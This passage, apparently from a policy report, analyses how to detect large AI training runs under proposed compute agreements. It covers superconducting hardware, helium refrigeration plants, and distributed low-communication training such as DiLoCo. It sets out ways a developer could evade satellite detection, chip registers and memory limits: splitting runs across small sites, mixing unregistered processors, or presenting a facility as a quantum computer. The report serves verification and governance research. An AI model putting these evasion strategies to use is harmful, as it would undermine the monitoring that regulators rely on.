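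*Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²* (2023) lists the obstacles as feature size, the number of layers, supplying current to the junctions, and flux trapping, in which a stray magnetic field gets stuck in the metal as it cools and upsets nearby circuits. Van Bael, Valente-Feliciano and colleagues (2025) made and tested structures to deal with flux trapping, as well as junctions and wires, and present them as steps toward large circuits.

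Small superconducting chips can already do useful work. In October 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory announced that the startup Great Sky's largest chip so far had sorted anomalies and forecast disruptions in recorded data from a fusion experiment, processing a million samples a second, according to ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026). Snowcap planned to produce test chips with customers at the end of 2026, according to eeNews Europe's *Snowcap raises 23m for super cooled computing*, but no results seem to be public yet. Training a frontier model on such hardware is still a long way off.

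### Memory and links to room temperature

Superconducting memory takes up a lot of space. An imec memory cell needs eight junctions and covers nearly 90 times the area of a cell in a 5-nanometer chip. Storing a trillion 16-bit weights in such cells would take about 30 square meters of chips.

imec therefore plans to use ordinary DRAM at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cooling is much cheaper there. The ideal is 2.9 W per watt, and a plant at 30% of the ideal would need about 10. Even so, each joule the memory uses would cost about 11 at the meter. At 5 pJ per bit, a site at the 0.17 pJ limit would have to use every byte it fetched in about 2,500 operations, compared with 235 for memory at room temperature. Large training runs can manage that for weights. DRAM also uses somewhat less energy when it is cold.

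The wires that carry data between the temperature stages also conduct heat inward. The baseline link for one board has 30,000 wires between 77 K and 4 K. Glass fiber conducts far less heat, and researchers at the University of Illinois have run a laser near 4 K at over 50 gigabits a second and connected it to a superconducting processor, according to Grainger College of Engineering's *Very Cold Computing Is a Very Hot Topic*. But a laser releases heat in the coldest part of the machine. If it used 1 pJ per bit, each bit would take 300 pJ of electricity at the meter, enough for 1,800 FLOP at the site. *CO-QLink* (2025) predicts that links will use less power than the computing units in a cold supercomputer, but the machine it describes would run entirely at 77 K.

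The equipment left at room temperature could matter more than any of this. The baseline run needs 250 MW on H100s. If storage, host servers and outside networking still used 5% of that, they would draw 12.5 MW, enough to put the run over the satellite floor without counting the refrigerator's power.

### Two real helium plants

Large physics laboratories already run the kind of plant that a superconducting AI computer would need. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has eight refrigerators, each of which can remove 18 kW of heat at 4.5 K and uses 4.2 MW of electricity. With the additional machines that cool the magnets to 1.8 K, the installed power is 40 MW, but Claudet reports that CERN ran the plant on about 25 MW. The installed equipment therefore indicates how much power the plant can use, not how much it does use, as at a data center.

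The German laboratory DESY put three refrigerators in one hall for its HERA collider. Each could remove 6.8 kW of heat at 4.4 K while also liquefying helium and cooling heat shields (Lebrun, 2026, *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators*). They used 280 W of electricity per watt of heat removed, so removing 6.8 kW would have taken 1.9 MW per refrigerator, or 5.7 MW for the hall. The other two tasks probably raised the total.

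A 10 MW superconducting site would resemble about two of CERN's eight refrigerators, or a somewhat larger version of DESY's hall. An observer might find the following equipment:

- **Compressors.** Rows of screw compressors squeeze the helium at room temperature and use most of the plant's electricity. They normally stand indoors.
- **Cold boxes.** These are large insulated vessels where the compressed gas cools by passing through heat exchangers and expansion turbines. HERA's had 14 exchangers and 7 turbines each. At some LHC sites, part of the cold box is underground.
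- **Helium tanks.** CERN stores gas at 20 times atmospheric pressure in tanks of 250 cubic meters. A tank that size could be 3.5 meters wide and 26 meters long, and it holds only about 0.8 tonnes. CERN also has insulated tanks for 120,000 liters of liquid, or about 15 tonnes.
- **Nitrogen tanks.** Many plants use liquid nitrogen to help with the first stage of cooling.
- **Cooling towers.** Up to 3.5 MW of the heat from each LHC refrigerator leaves through cooling water.

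A tentative plan for the Linear Collider, a proposed accelerator, also includes a gas bag, recovery compressors and a purifier, because helium is too expensive to let escape.

The helium tanks are probably the easiest part of the cooling plant to see from above, but estimates of the computer's size based on them could be too high or too low. The amount of helium depends mainly on the volume the plant has to fill, not on how much heat it removes. The LHC, for example, contains 135 tonnes of helium, about 60% of it in 24 kilometers of magnets. A compact computer might need only a few tanks, which from above look much like the tanks for propane or other gases at many factories.

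Nitrogen deliveries could be more conspicuous. In *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, a presentation from the American defense research agency DARPA, Joshi (2025) calculates that removing 111 kW by boiling liquid nitrogen takes about 18 million kilograms a year. That is about 50 tonnes, or two or three road tankers, a day. A developer could avoid the traffic by installing a closed refrigerator for the 77 K stage and paying for the electricity.

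Compressors of several megawatts are loud and run around the clock, so they might produce a steady tone or vibration that nearby sensors could detect. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the distance at which such a plant can be recognized, and thick walls or other noise nearby would reduce it.

### Few suppliers, but a second-hand market

Purchases may be the best evidence. Air Liquide of France and Linde of Germany are the two main suppliers of large helium refrigerators, and both supplied CERN. Air Liquide's *Helium refrigeration around 4.5 K* also lists the fusion experiments KSTAR and ITER and the American X-ray laser LCLS-II, while Linde's *Helium refrigeration system* mentions DESY. Each customer is a well-known laboratory, so an order for an 18 kW machine from an unknown company would stand out much more than an order for chillers.

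Tracking new orders would miss reused plants, though. Helium plants outlive the projects they were built for. CERN reused the four refrigerators from its previous collider for the LHC. Two refrigerators from the HERA collider now cool a German X-ray laser, and Brookhaven still runs a plant it bought for an accelerator that was later canceled. A government could take over a plant from one of its own laboratories without ordering anything. It could also develop its own refrigerators, which would take longer but avoid foreign suppliers.

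### Who else has such equipment

Helium use alone is a weak sign of a superconducting computer. Hospitals use helium to cool the magnets in MRI scanners, and factories use it to make chips and optical fiber and to test for leaks. But these users mostly need gas, or a few thousand liters of liquid with a small cooler, rather than megawatts of helium compressors. Particle accelerators and fusion experiments are the main users of refrigerators on the scale of CERN's, though plants that liquefy helium at gas fields use similar machines.

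Some quantum computers also need large helium plants, which makes them a harder case. The American company PsiQuantum is building quantum computers near Brisbane and in Chicago. It makes its cryostats, the insulated vessels that hold the cold parts, in Minnesota (Jones, 2026, *Major US quantum opportunity lies in supply chain, PsiQuantum co-founder says*). In Australia, it chose a former paper mill site, partly for its power and utility connections. In Chicago, crews put up about 500 tons of steel in six days (ExecutiveBiz, *PsiQuantum Begins Quantum Facility Construction in Chicago*). PsiQuantum hasn't published figures for its cooling plants, so their size can't be compared.

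Both sites are public, and nothing suggests they are anything other than what PsiQuantum describes. But a developer could present a superconducting AI computer as a quantum computer, and the cooling plant would be consistent with that claim. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to look inside the cryostat, or at least check how much data went in and out.

A helium plant is more distinctive than a data center that uses the same power. The world had hundreds of data centers above 10 MW by 2023 but probably has only a few dozen helium plants that large, so an agency that found an unexplained one would have few innocent explanations to check. Finding the plant would be harder, because the compressors and cold boxes are indoors and the outdoor cooling looks like that of any other 10 MW industrial site. A program trained to recognize data centers in satellite images might well miss it.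 These signs therefore help someone who tracks equipment orders or can visit the site, but do little for someone searching images or infrared data.

### How far the signs shrink

Equal power is also a generous comparison, because the point of such a computer is to use less power for the same work. The table applies imec's 2024 figures to 100-day runs at 35% utilization. The last column compares the heat at 4 K with the 18 kW that one LHC refrigerator can remove.

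| Machine | Heat at 4 K | Electricity | LHC refrigerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-board stack | 1 kW | 0.5 MW | 0.06 |
| Run of Grok 4's size | 8 kW | 4 MW | 0.5 |
| Run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 50 kW | 25 MW | 2.8 |

imec expects a single stack to need a commercial cooler the size of three server racks. The cooler would fit in a basement, and a visitor might not distinguish it from the helium liquefiers that many university physics departments have. A run of Grok 4's size would need a refrigerator comparable to one of HERA's. Such refrigerators are rarely bought, but one would not stand out as a landmark. Only the largest run would need more than one refrigerator of CERN's size.

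The cooling plant doesn't shrink quite as fast as the heat it removes, because small refrigerators are less efficient. If the finished circuits gave off ten times as much heat as imec expects, the run of Grok 4's size would need about 40 MW and four or five refrigerators like the LHC's, which together would be one of the biggest helium plants in the world. That would be a large industrial site, using several times the power of the satellite floor.

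## Training runs spread over several sites

The calculations so far are for runs at a single site. But a detection floor applies to each site separately, and a developer can lower the power at each site by dividing a run among several, without improving the hardware.

### Total power and power per site

A run's total power determines how much electricity it uses and how much heat it releases, but the power at each site determines the size of the substation, generators and cooling plant that an outsider might notice. The 250 MW baseline run would account for about 0.05% of American electricity demand, far too little to stand out in national statistics. An observer would therefore have to find the sites one by one and then establish that they work together.

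With equal sites, the break-even multiplier falls in proportion to their number:

break-even multiplier at each site = total facility power ÷ (number of sites × detection floor)

The table uses the 10 MW floor from the satellite test.

| Sites | 250 MW run, power per site | Multiplier needed | 1,000 MW run, power per site | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 MW | 25 | 1,000 MW | 100 |
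| 5 | 50 MW | 5 | 200 MW | 20 |
| 25 | 10 MW | None | 40 MW | 4 |
| 100 | 2.5 MW | None | 10 MW | None |

If the sites are unequal, the largest one sets the multiplier.

Splitting a training run among several sites reduces the power at each site as much as most of the new hardware would. Photonic processors that fit into today's servers might realistically cut a site's energy by a factor of one to three, and splitting the run evenly among three sites would match the top of that range. The two reductions multiply, so using five sites with hardware five times as efficient would bring each site's share of the baseline run down to the floor. On Nvidia's Rubin chips with 8-bit arithmetic, the same run needs 24 to 36 MW, which three or four sites could share at about 10 MW each.

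The formula assumes that spreading a run wastes nothing. How close that is to the truth depends on how the sites communicate.

### Linked campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that pool computers over the internet. Only the companies have come near frontier scale.

Training runs spread over several sites mostly use the same synchronous method as runs in a single building, in which each site holds a copy of the model and exchanges results with the others after every batch. According to the research notes *Multicluster training*, Google links groups of its TPUs this way within and across data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a similar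 method on a 340-billion-weight model in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the availability of land and power as the reason for spreading out, and reports 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network. It doesn't name a model trained across both sites.

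Meta trained its Muse Wonder models at Prometheus in Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs work together across several buildings, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026). The network can also connect different regions. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that the network joins several generations of Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes similar networks that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing because a single building often can't provide enough power or cooling.

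The sites in a distributed run are still large. Epoch AI worked out how a developer could spread a 10 GW run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW. The average is about 435 MW, so hardware would have to be 43 times as efficient to bring a typical site down to the satellite floor.

The plan would also require 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable, which would be another sign of training. The sites would process a batch roughly every five seconds and would have to exchange results within a quarter of a second to avoid lengthening training by more than 5%. That requires a bandwidth of six petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. But burying cable across many states takes permits and crews, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large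 campus when they can get enough power for one.

### Training separately and synchronizing occasionally

Low-communication training works over much slower links. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps without communicating with the others. The sites then calculate how much each weight has changed since the last exchange, average those changes and resume training from a common model.

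Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. After 100 steps, one site has moved it to 0.56 and another to 0.52. The changes of 0.06 and 0.02 average 0.04, so both sites continue from 0.54. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works better than a plain average. Exchanging results every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 100.

The drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good copies can be worse than either. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly even after an exchange. This reduces the time processors spend waiting, but the paper finds that it has to be balanced against the stability of training.

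Estimates vary of how much computation is lost by splitting a training run across sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one group of processors to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend, it estimates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single cluster.

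Google's newer results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each group trains at its own pace while a central program merges the updates that have arrived. With eight groups, models of up to nine billion weights did about as well as conventionally trained ones. A five-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for its conventional counterpart. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide.

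The loss affects the break-even calculation because wasted computation still uses electricity. On the trend that Epoch AI extends, training at 25 sites would take about 1.9 times as much computation as training at one. The baseline run would then draw about 470 MW in total, or 19 MW per site, and getting each site down to 10 MW would take about 55 sites. If Google's results held at that scale, 25 sites would be enough. Either way, spreading the run doesn't reduce its total power and may more than double it.

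Letting groups of processors train at their own pace could also weaken an electrical sign of training, because the groups' power demand would not rise and fall together. The processors inside each group would still pause at the same time.

The published runs were much too small to show whether any of this works at the frontier. The five-billion-weight model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of what Grok 4 took. The largest DiLoCo-type run known in May 2026, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. On H100s over 100 days, a run of that size would need a quarter of a megawatt. That is too little for satellites to detect even in a single building, so the run can't show that spreading training over several sites hides it.

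Its developers also weren't hiding it. Projects that train over the internet recruit participants publicly and announce their results. Nobody seems to have tested whether an outsider could discover such a run without being told about it.

The gap may have narrowed since May. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, it estimated, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but it doubts that such networks will gather enough computers this decade. The forecast covers volunteers and small companies, so it is weak evidence about a government that already owns the chips.

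### What spreading a run would cost

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wrote the strictest of the proposed agreements, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of clusters larger than 16 H100s. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, asks whether sites too small to register could together break such limits.

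Rahman concludes that thermal and electrical monitoring could not detect sites with only 16 H100s. His simulation suggests that a developer with up to two years could use such sites to exceed every limit he considers. The hardware would cost about $31 million for 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion, about 120 times as much, for 10^26 FLOP.

The cost rises steeply because efficiency falls as sites are added. In the simulation, a run that matched the training computation of Llama 3.1-405B would be only 15% efficient, so its processors would have to do more than six times as much work as in a fully efficient run. The 10^26 case needs about 4,700 sites and 75,000 chips, which together would draw up to 110 MW.

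Rahman also claims that spread-out training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models," but his own figures don't support this. Small sites can't hold large models, so the developer would have to train a smaller model for much longer than is efficient. He estimates that the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the compute used to train GPT-4. He considers this adjustment too harsh for mild overtraining, but the overtraining here is extreme.

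All these numbers are extrapolations. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then applied them to up to 250 times more copies. He is confident that spread-out training can exceed the lower limits, but much less sure of precise figures above 10^26 FLOP.

### Signs that grow with the number of sites

Spreading a training run over more sites takes more purchases and more money, and more people know about it. Every site needs someone to install and maintain the machines, and Rahman points out that any of these people could report it. He also expects financial investigators to notice private spending on this scale. He argues that a register of chips works especially well against spread-out training because developers need more chips to make up for the lost efficiency.

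Each site also gives inspectors another chance to find one. If they had an independent 5% chance of recognizing each site, they would find at least one of 25 sites 72% of the time. But recognizing a small computer room is easier than proving that it belongs to a larger run. Rahman acknowledges this problem, though he thinks inspecting even one site could produce evidence that exposes the others.

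He recommends a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections. He advises against monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted and low-communication training adds little to it. He rates none of his countermeasures above medium against a state, and he rates whistleblower programs low because a foreign program can't easily reach people inside a state project.

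MIRI's Technical Governance Team responded by adding a memory limit to its proposed agreement. The limit, described in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside AI processors. Sixteen H100s have that much. The limit would force a developer to use about five times as many sites. According to the post, this would nearly double the cost, while Rahman's paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

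MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret under the revised agreement. Its post summarizes Rahman's research, so it doesn't independently confirm his findings. MIRI is also more confident than Rahman, who warns in his paper that no single measure would defeat a determined state.

### Which of these signs depend on GPUs

| Sign | As the number of sites grows | Tied to GPUs or other known chips? |
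|---|---|---|
| Building, cooling and power at each site | Shrinks | No |
| Total power | Stays the same or grows | No, but better hardware reduces it |
| Dedicated fiber between sites | Grows | No |
| Staff | Grows | No |
| Money | Grows | No, but prices of new hardware are unknown |
| Chips bought | Grows as efficiency falls | Yes, a register lists known types |
| High-bandwidth memory | Each site holds less | Yes, other machines may not use it |

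The chip register and the memory limit, the two measures designed specifically for AI hardware, are the most closely tied to GPUs. Analog in-memory chips, for example, could hold a large model without any high-bandwidth memory. A limit on every kind of memory would cover these chips, but also a great many ordinary servers. Even the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents works for an unfamiliar processor only if inspectors know how fast it trains models.

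Different kinds of hardware can also work on the same run. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two types of Google TPU without making the groups wait for each other. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, but the model did about as well as when the groups waited. They didn't try anything as different as a photonic or analog processor. If such a processor could calculate updates accurately enough, a run might combine registered GPUs with unregistered machines.

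Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. Three require access to AI chips, through security features built into the chips, taps on the connections between them, or sensors that measure things such as their power use. The other three (whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence work) rely on people and would apply to any hardware. They need the least new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal those people are.

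More efficient hardware would reduce the number of sites needed. A developer whose machines were five times as efficient as H100s could bring the baseline run down to the satellite floor with five sites instead of 25, and would need fewer technicians, buildings and links. Splitting up superconducting computers would also waste power, because small helium refrigerators are less efficient than large ones. With machines 25 times as efficient as H100s, the developer wouldn't need to divide the run, and inspectors would have to look for the people, money and factories behind the new processors.
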